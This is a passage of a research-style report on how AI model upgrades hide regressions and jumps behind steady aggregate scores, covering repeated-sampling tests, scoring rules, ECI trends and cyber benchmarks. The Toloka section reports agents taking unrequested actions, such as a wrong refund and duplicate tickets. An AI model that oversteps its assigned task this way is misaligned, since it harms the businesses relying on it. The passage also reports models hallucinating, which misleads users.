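| The same coding problems, after removing text that isn't code | 52 | 70 |

The last two rows come from the same output. The June version put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Testing the code as written therefore shows a loss of 42 points, while removing the marks first shows a gain of 18. On the medical questions, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

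The prime-number result was the most disputed. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that neither version was checking for factors, so the March version scored far higher on a test made up entirely of primes only because its usual answer happened to be correct.

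Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did much better, as the table shows. But the two teams had chosen very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that none would be easy to recognize as composite. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor that small. A model that called multiples of 2, 3 and 5 composite and everything else prime would score about 91% on their test. The March version was therefore better at telling primes from obvious composites with this prompt, but the result doesn't show that it could tell whether a harder number was prime.

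Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version did, in answers that averaged 638 characters, while the June version's answers averaged four. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from writing out the steps. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the ability.

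Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company whose software sends a fixed prompt suffers the same loss whether the model has lost a skill or only performs worse on that prompt. But the distinction matters when testing for hidden regressions, because a tester who sees a lower score on one prompt needs to try others to find out whether the model has lost a skill.

### Why one answer per question misleads

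*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) studied "negative flips", answers that turn from right to wrong after an update. Counting them from one answer per version is unreliable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If two identical models each answer a question correctly half the time, a tester who asks each once has a 25% chance of seeing a negative flip and a 25% chance of seeing the reverse.

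Comparisons on only a few tasks are hard to interpret. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini kept the same overall accuracy on 12 classification tasks after an update but got different tasks right. A hidden loss would produce this pattern, but with 12 tasks it could easily be luck.

The remedy is to ask each question many times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and borrowed a measure from clinical psychology. Therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the error of the questionnaire. Cacioli treated each question as the patient:

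RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and S is the estimated noise in the difference. The change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Update | Change in mean score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
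| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (7 to 8 billion) | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

In total, 21.3% of questions changed for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen, and in both cases the losses nearly cancelled the gains.

The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these questions. Cacioli used one value of S for every question in a pair of models. The models answered many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and these questions lowered the estimate because they showed no visible noise. For Llama, two extra correct answers out of ten were enough to pass the published threshold. If two identical models each got a question right half the time, their scores would differ by at least two answers in about half of all comparisons.

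But most of the flagged changes were much larger. The median change was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine out of ten for Qwen, while two identical models would differ by five or more no more than about 4% of the time. There is therefore good evidence that answers moved in both directions, although the exact percentages are doubtful.

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single answer to each question from each version, produced with the randomness switched off. The single-answer comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) on which repeated asking had shown a reliable change. It also showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) had shown no reliable change when asked repeatedly.

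### Fifty answers from each GPT version

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 benchmark items. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. They gave each model every item 50 times, collecting 135,000 responses.

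For each upgrade and benchmark, they decided which items had changed as follows:

1. They calculated each version's success rate on the item and applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both versions were equally likely to succeed. A fall from 50 correct answers to 40 has a probability of about 0.1%. A fall from 30 to 20 has one of about 7%, because scores near the middle vary more by chance.
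2. They corrected for testing many items at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction makes the threshold stricter, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged items are false alarms.
3. They required the success rate to have changed by at least 20 percentage points, to exclude changes too small to matter in practice.
4. They pooled the 100 results for each item, randomly relabelled half as "old" and half as "new", and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. This permutation check shows how many changes the method would report if the versions were identical.

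The table gives the results under strict scoring. Items marked "unclear" may or may not have changed by 20 points, and the remaining items were practically unchanged.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
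| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

All nine comparisons show both gains and losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the mean IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, but scores on 25 of the 300 items fell by at least 20 points each. Those losses lowered the mean by at least 1.7 points, so gains on other items must have raised it by at least 3.6, almost twice the increase a leaderboard would show.

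Some changes also reversed in the next version. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sol reuses answers from the other two comparisons, so the nine rows contain less independent evidence than they seem to.

#### How firm the changes are

The permutation check found no false changes at the 95th percentile in any of the nine comparisons. This was close to guaranteed, because when nothing has changed, the correction for multiple tests already keeps the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%. In the real data, where many items did change, the correction allows up to 5% of the flagged items to be false alarms. Across the table that would be about 23 of 457, too few to affect the main result.

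The 20-point minimum matters more on small benchmarks. Lowering it to 10 points hardly changes the table, because few changes under 20 points pass the significance test. Raising it to 25 points halves the number of Omni-MATH problems on which GPT-5.5 counts as worse than GPT-5.4, from six to three.

Xu and Wu also picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model, to see what a tester who collected only one would find. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items flipped from right to wrong, but only 87 of them were among the 202 that had reliably worsened. So the single answers missed more than half of the 202, and showed ten of them as improvements.

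#### What the test conditions leave out

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' results had room to change. They tried 30 items from each of 11 candidates and looked for items on which at least one model succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. On Omni-MATH hard, 70% of items met that condition, compared with 27% on GPQA Diamond and 7% on MMLU-Pro, both of which they rejected. This was a sensible way to find changes, but the share of items that changed, 12% to 24%, is therefore not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The share would probably be smaller on a nearly saturated benchmark.

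Every model ran at medium reasoning effort, but GPT-5.4 generated an average of 7,653 tokens per Omni-MATH problem and GPT-5.5 only 3,705. A new version can therefore do worse on a question because it spends less effort on it by default. That is still a loss for a user who keeps the setting, but a higher setting might remove it.

Every call was a single question and answer, so the results don't cover long conversations or tasks that use tools. Xu and Wu also tested the models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026. If OpenAI changed how it ran its models during those two weeks, the comparison would mix the effects of that change with those of the upgrade. Alternating between the models would have reduced this risk.

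### Strict and loose scoring

The drop in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to Sol almost disappears under a different scoring rule. The benchmark's official software can check a response exactly as written, or check it again after cleaning up its formatting. For example, a response that must begin with a particular word could fail the strict check because the model bolded the word with asterisks.

| Model | Strict score | Loose score | Gap |
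|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7 | 69.7 | 9.0 |

The strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Out of 15,000 responses, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while wrong answers rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. The new version did about as well at the task but gave more answers in a format that failed the check, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023.

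Which score to use depends on how the output is used. A stray asterisk may break a program that reads the response, so a drop in the strict score matters to whoever runs that program. A person reading the response would hardly notice the asterisk. A composite would show a decline in instruction following if it included only the strict score, and no change if it included only the loose one.

Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so gains and losses could still cancel out even where the loose score is flat. Repeating the classification under loose scoring would show how many of the 40 IFBench items that got worse did so only because of formatting.

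Formatting doesn't explain the 4.1-point fall on Omni-MATH. Sol had no format failures there, and GPT-5.5 had only 26 in 5,000 responses.

### When worse answers amount to a weaker skill

Xu and Wu call an item "reliably regressed" if a model's success rate on it falls far enough. An item can regress in this sense without the model losing an ability. For example, a model might fail one geometry problem because it now prefers a different method, even though it solves other geometry problems as well as before.

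A simple check is whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on 15 Omni-MATH items and higher on nine. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the lower mean is weak evidence that Sol is worse at olympiad mathematics in general. On IFBench, Sol scored lower on 40 items and higher on 20. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The IFBench loss is therefore more systematic, but it came mostly from formatting.

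The evidence that a model has lost a skill would be stronger if its scores fell on most of the items that require the skill, including items whose individual changes are too small to classify, but held steady on similar items that don't require it. The drop should also appear on new questions, with different prompts and answer formats, and at higher effort settings. Otherwise, the tester may only have found a quirk of one set of questions.

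Xu and Wu's subject scores show no clear case of this. The largest fall on SuperGPQA was 27.5 points in military science from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but it rests on four questions, and Sol recovered 16 of those points. In the three largest subjects, science, engineering and medicine, the only fall of more than half a point was 3.2 points in medicine, and Sol scored higher than before the fall.

Cacioli used 500 questions in each of four subjects and found more of a pattern. After the Llama update, about two physics questions improved for every three that got worse, while the other subjects gained on balance. After the Qwen update, only law lost on balance. Differences this large between subjects would be unlikely by chance. Some changes have a simpler explanation, since a question the old version always answered correctly can only get worse. Cacioli argues that this would affect every subject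 alike, but that is true only if the old version had similar scores in each, because a subject with more perfect scores has more room to fall.

Performance on a whole task can also get worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely AI models' essay marks agreed with reference marks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Here, too, ability and behaviour are hard to separate, because each update also changed how severely the model marked. A model that ranks essays just as well but marks them all lower will agree less with the reference marks.

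#### Why a single ability score can't show opposite movements

Some statistical methods cannot represent mixed changes. Xu and Wu describe a study that used dynamic item response theory to track ability over time in 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Like the ECI, this method gives each version one ability number, so a rise in ability means a higher expected chance of success on every question. The fitted model therefore can't describe an upgrade that improves algebra and harms geometry. The raw answers could contain such a change, but the study had only one answer per question from each version, which was not enough to separate real losses from noise.

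Adding one term to such a model's formula would make room for a loss. *CurveShift* (2026) does this to test whether newer AI agents improved by a different amount on hard tasks than their general ability predicts. With the hard tasks replaced by questions that need a particular skill, the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b + δ × new × skill

where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the version's general ability, b is the question's difficulty, "new" is 1 for the newer version and 0 for the older one, and "skill" is 1 for questions that need the skill. Suppose the old version gets 60% of both translation and other questions right. If θ rises by 0.3 and δ is −0.8, its successor gets 67% of the other questions right but only 48% of the translation questions. A δ clearly below zero shows that the skill fell behind the rest, and the skill has actually got worse if θ rose by less than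 δ took away.

*CurveShift* had to fix the slopes and each model's ability before estimating the extra term, δ, because δ and the slopes could explain nearly the same pattern. Testers would also need to choose the skill's questions before seeing the results. If they picked questions on which the model had got worse, δ would be negative even without a common cause.

### Losses that share a cause

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a common cause. It compares GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Terra, on 711 business workflows. Toloka sells AI data and evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in advising readers to test upgrades on real workflows. But it reported several faults in its own grading and showed that removing the affected tasks barely changed the results.

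The workflows came from six fields, including airlines, logistics and travel. A model had to read records and company policies and then update a database. It passed only if the database ended up in exactly the right state. Each model tried each workflow five times.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

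Both new models scored lower at both effort settings, so more effort did not remove the loss. Yet Sol beat GPT-5.5, with both at their highest settings, on seven of the eight public agent benchmarks that Toloka examined. On the eighth, a telecoms test that also required exact changes to records, Sol scored 85.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.9%. Artificial Analysis ran that test, so Toloka's own tasks and software can't fully explain the lower scores.

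Toloka then examined every workflow on which one model succeeded at least four times out of five and the other at most once. Across the four comparisons, GPT-5.6 lost 123 of these workflows and gained 30. With only five attempts per model, chance would produce some of these large differences, but it would produce about as many gains as losses.

About two-thirds of the 123 losses involved extra actions or wrong values. In one, the model calculated that a customer was owed $662 but refunded $697. In others, it completed the task and then opened a duplicate case or an unnecessary ticket. Only three or four losses involved a failure to find needed information. This looks much more like a weakness in one skill, making only the required changes and then stopping, than like unrelated errors. Software without access to the grades also found more duplicate actions in all four comparisons.

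The explanation for the losses is less certain than the counts. The AI reviewers that classified the losses knew which model had produced each result and whether it had passed. Toloka also tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it says it can't rule out an unseen change in how OpenAI ran the models. The losses weren't universal, since Sol improved on the manufacturing workflows.

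A composite score could easily hide a loss like this. In Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a two-point gain on Terminal-Bench would cancel a four-point loss on AutomationBench-AA, which also tests office workflows.

### Training a new version to keep old right answers

Developers can try to prevent some of these losses. Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a compatibility adapter, a small add-on trained to keep an updated model from getting wrong what its predecessor got right. According to Cacioli, it reduced these errors, called negative flips, by up to 40%. Because the researchers counted flips from single answers, some of the flips they prevented may have been noise rather than lasting losses.

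A low number of negative flips doesn't show that a new version has improved, since a version that copied every answer from the old one would have none. Developers therefore also need to report the wrong answers that became right, and to check that training hasn't preserved old mistakes.

Protecting only the questions most at risk would take less work, but they are hard to identify in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates to the open Llama and Qwen models and found no universal signal for which questions a model would stop answering correctly. A developer therefore has to rerun the old questions on the new version, several times each.

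## The record of frontier releases: a steady index beside jumps, plateaus and losses

The ECI puts the leading models since 2023 on one scale, so it can show whether general progress was steady while progress in single abilities was not. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The table compares some of the record-holders with a line of that slope through GPT-5's score.

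| Model | Release | ECI | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.0 |

No model is more than two points from the line, which is within the usual uncertainty of two or three points either way.

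The index was less regular before that. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI puts the overall pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The record rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, which is nearly 11 months of progress at the later rate. Reasoning models did better at many things at once, so the change showed up in the index. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of general progress within two or three months. A jump in one skill is much harder to detect from the index.

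### How large a gain the index predicts

A benchmark score can climb very fast without any hidden jump. In the ECI formula, the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the benchmark's slope for each ECI point a model gains. Going from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds by 2.77, which takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, where it is 0.08. At 14 ECI points a year, the rise takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

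The next table shows what a year of ordinary progress does to a score on each kind of benchmark.

| Score now | A year later, slope 0.21 | A year later, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 83% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |

A smooth index predicts a rise from 5% to 50% in a year on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, even though that rise looks like a breakthrough on a chart. The same rise would leave a residual of 36 points on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML.

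A residual also has to be larger than the ordinary scatter of scores. Epoch AI starts its fit by assuming that scores on a typical benchmark scatter around the curve by about 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale and by less near 0% and 100%, then adjusts that figure for each benchmark. If two scores each scatter independently by 10 points, the difference between them scatters by about 14. A residual of 10 or 15 points in a model's gain is therefore unremarkable, while one of 40 would be hard to attribute to scatter.

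The test has two weaknesses. If the benchmark is one of the ECI's own inputs, a jump on it raises the index a little and so shrinks the residual. More seriously, Epoch AI estimates slopes from the same scores that might contain the jump, so on a new benchmark with few results, a sudden gain by one model can look just like a steep slope.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules by acting. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. The best of these models is about 11 points above the worst on the ECI.

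| Model | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 62.7% | 0.52 |

The log-odds rise by 5.81 from the first row to the last, over a gain of 11 ECI points. This implies a slope of about 0.53 per ECI point, two and a half times ARC-AGI's. At ARC-AGI's slope, a model that started at 0.5% and gained 11 ECI points would have reached about 5%. The actual score is 58 percentage points higher, which is far outside the usual scatter.

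But that result depends mostly on Opus 4.6's score of 0.50%. The implied slope is 0.67 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, but only 0.31 between Opus 5 and Astra, which both scored well away from zero. Log-odds magnify differences near zero, so going from 0.1% to 0.5% counts for as much as going from 50% to 83%. If Opus 4.6 had scored 2%, the overall slope would have been 0.40, and if it had scored 0.1%, 0.68. Predicting backwards from Astra's 62.7% with ARC-AGI's slope gives Opus 4.6 an expected score of 14%, so the residual is 14 points instead of 58.

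The scoring rule may also explain part of the steepness. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says Astra used actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96% of levels. When scores depend on efficiency, a model that finishes a puzzle only after many wasted actions can score close to zero, and its score rises quickly once it wastes fewer.

The harness matters even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model, using a harness with OpenAI's own method of managing what the model remembers. The model scored 62.7% on the same day with ARC Prize's standard harness. Changing the harness therefore added 37 points, more than the 32 that separate Astra from Opus 5 in the table above. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compares the 99.9% with scores from older models that ran under less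 favourable conditions. A plot of those scores over time would show a jump that came partly from the harness.

Kamradt calls Astra's result a step change, and it may well be one. But the three scores on the standard harness also fit a benchmark on which every model's score would rise steeply at about this level of general ability. Testing models from other developers with ECIs between 155 and 166 would separate the two explanations. If their scores fall on the same steep curve, the benchmark explains the jump. If they stay near the bottom, Opus 5 and Astra gained something that the index doesn't capture.

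### FrontierMath, where the problems changed

In *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the technology news site *The Decoder* reported scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 88% in June. That looks like a rise of nearly 80 points in half a year.

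Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit addressed errors in 42% of the original problems across all four tiers, and that scores on the new version are higher across the board. The 88% is from the new version, while a result from early 2026 would have been from the old one.

Most of the rise was real, even if the correction had the largest effect it could have had. In that extreme case, 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors and every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, so no model could have scored above 58% on the old version. Fable 5, which scores 88% on the corrected version, would have scored about 51% on the old one, so the correction would have added 37 points. It would have added only about 7 points for a model that scored 10% on the old version, and Opus 4.5 would still have been below 18% on the corrected problems.

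The steady rise in the ECI and the steepness of the test account for most of the climb. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are 3.8 points apart on the ECI, and their scores on the new version imply a slope of about 0.23, close to ARC-AGI's. Extending that slope down to Opus 4.5, which has an ECI of 150.0, gives a predicted score of 28%. This leaves a residual of 10 to 20 points, or a little more, compared with a normal scatter of about 14.

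The slope is uncertain because the corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems. Fable 5's 13-point lead amounts to five or six problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. By September, OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra, which leaves one problem unsolved and almost no room for the series to show further gains in mathematics, whether gradual or abrupt.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has better evidence of a jump in one ability while the general index stayed on its trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and it timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

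AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was at first available only to selected organisations, were both well above the trend. But GPT-5.5's general ECI was 158.7 and its Pro version's was 161.7, on either side of the 159.9 that the ECI trend line predicts for its release date.

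AISI can't say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, because it didn't have enough long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and none takes more than 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate the length of task the models can complete. It is still fairly clear that both models were above the trend, but AISI left open whether they were a single break from it or the start of a faster one.

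#### Months ahead of schedule

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public and company benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Measuring the lead in months avoids most of the trouble with stretched scales.

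Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5's general ECI was 0.8 points above the line, which is less than a month of progress, so a reader who followed only the general index would have had no reason to look more closely at this family of models.

The general ECI didn't show the jump, mainly because it contains almost no cybersecurity tests. At the index's usual pace, Mythos Preview's seven-month lead equals about 8 points. Even if cybersecurity had been one of ten equally weighted fields in a composite, that lead would have raised the total by only 0.8 points, well within the error of a typical ECI score.

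Several of the cyber benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so the two models seemed about equal. Epoch AI found that the gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some of the early comparisons had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was about level with GPT-5.5. AISI saw a similar difference between versions of Mythos Preview. A later version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before.

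#### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

Even a cybersecurity score averages different skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure exploit writing, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is clear.

The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is mixed. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, just as companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, so the spike could come from more searching rather than a more capable model. Curl, a very widely used and heavily audited piece of software, was a hard test for the model, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead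 maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project already used.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, shows similarly uneven progress. It describes continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks, which a single cyber score would have combined.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports what it calls a sharp increase on a test called FrontierCyber. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. The difference of 23 percentage points is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

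It is less certain whether this was a hidden jump. Astra's general ECI is about 4 points above Sol's. If FrontierCyber scores rose as steeply with ECI as ARC-AGI scores do, that difference would predict 66 solved challenges. Astra solved 86, and the extra 20 would be a residual of 9 percentage points. If the scores rose as slowly as WeirdML's, the prediction would be 44 and the residual 19 points. Neither residual is far outside the normal scatter. But a gain in line with the index can still change what a model can be used for, and a company worried about attackers has to deal with 86 solved challenges in either case.

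### Time horizons in different fields

METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons, described in the introduction, found very different growth rates in different fields. AISI's cyber figures can now be compared with it.

| Field | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (METR, 2025) | 3 months | 16 times |
| Software (AISI's estimate from METR's data) | 4.2 months | 7 times |
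| Cybersecurity (AISI, February 2026 estimate) | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Cybersecurity (AISI, November 2025 estimate) | 8 months | 3 times |
| Driver assistance (METR, 2025) | 20 months | 1.5 times |

The rows aren't exactly comparable, because they cover different periods and use different success rates. METR's 2025 comparison uses the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, while the middle three rows mostly use 80%. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is much too large for these differences to explain.

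An index can rise in a straight line despite all of this. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly the rate for software. At the same rate, the time horizon for driver assistance would grow sevenfold in a year, but it grows only 1.5-fold.

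The estimated rates of progress are themselves uncertain. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, and both figures are based on only a few models. The drop may reflect a mix of faster progress and better estimation.

If time horizons double every 4.2 months, the gap of 40 to 100 times that METR found between software tasks and operating a computer by sight amounts to a constant delay of about two years. Later scores show that models have become better at operating computers, but nobody has converted those scores into comparable horizons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary desktop programs, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The 7-point gain in score doesn't include this time saving, which might matter more to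 an office.

### Weak spots in the leading models

OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the earlier o1 on the general ECI (147.1, up from 142.7), but it hallucinated more often on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The system card OpenAI published with o3 in April 2025 gave a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. For a user who needs a model to admit ignorance, o3 was still worse than o1.

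Hallucination remained a problem after o3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, from June 2026, reports that Fable 5 took first place on AA-Omniscience, the factual test in Artificial Analysis' index, because it got more answers right. Its hallucination rate was 55%, in the middle of the field. The two tests define and measure hallucination differently, so o3's 33% and Fable 5's 55% don't form a trend. They do show that a model can lead on general ability and factual knowledge and still be only average at declining to answer when it doesn't know.

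#### The top model is not the top at everything

In September 2026, Astra had the highest general ECI. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a general score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra in general, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. Expressed as time, Astra was about three and a half months ahead of its general level in mathematics and nearly two months behind it in software.

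Independent testers found something similar in its successor. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a new test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has only about 19, so its score has a standard error of around 11 points. Lee's result and this one are more convincing together than either is alone.

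Astra also trailed on Humanity's Last Exam. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, which kept only results from comparable test conditions, gives Astra 57.2% and Fable 65.0% with tools. Given Astra's 2-point lead on the ECI, its expected score was 68% to 74%, depending on the slope, so it fell 11 to 17 points short. That shortfall is about the size of the normal scatter, and the two models' ECI scores are close enough for their order to be uncertain. The comparison is also between two developers' models on one date. Astra's score would count as a loss only if an earlier OpenAI model had scored higher under the same conditions.

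Small leads in tables like this depend on who ran the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in Journal du Net's figures and by 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's.

#### What barely moved in 2026

Plateaus are hard to find in the 2026 results, partly because new tests keep replacing old ones. Learning from experience is one candidate. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that they struggle to do so. This fits the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 for storing long-term memories. But EBR-bench has results from only one date, so it can't show whether this weakness has persisted over time.

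Epoch AI's tests on its own work cover a longer period. In February, one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, repeated the exercise in October with a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

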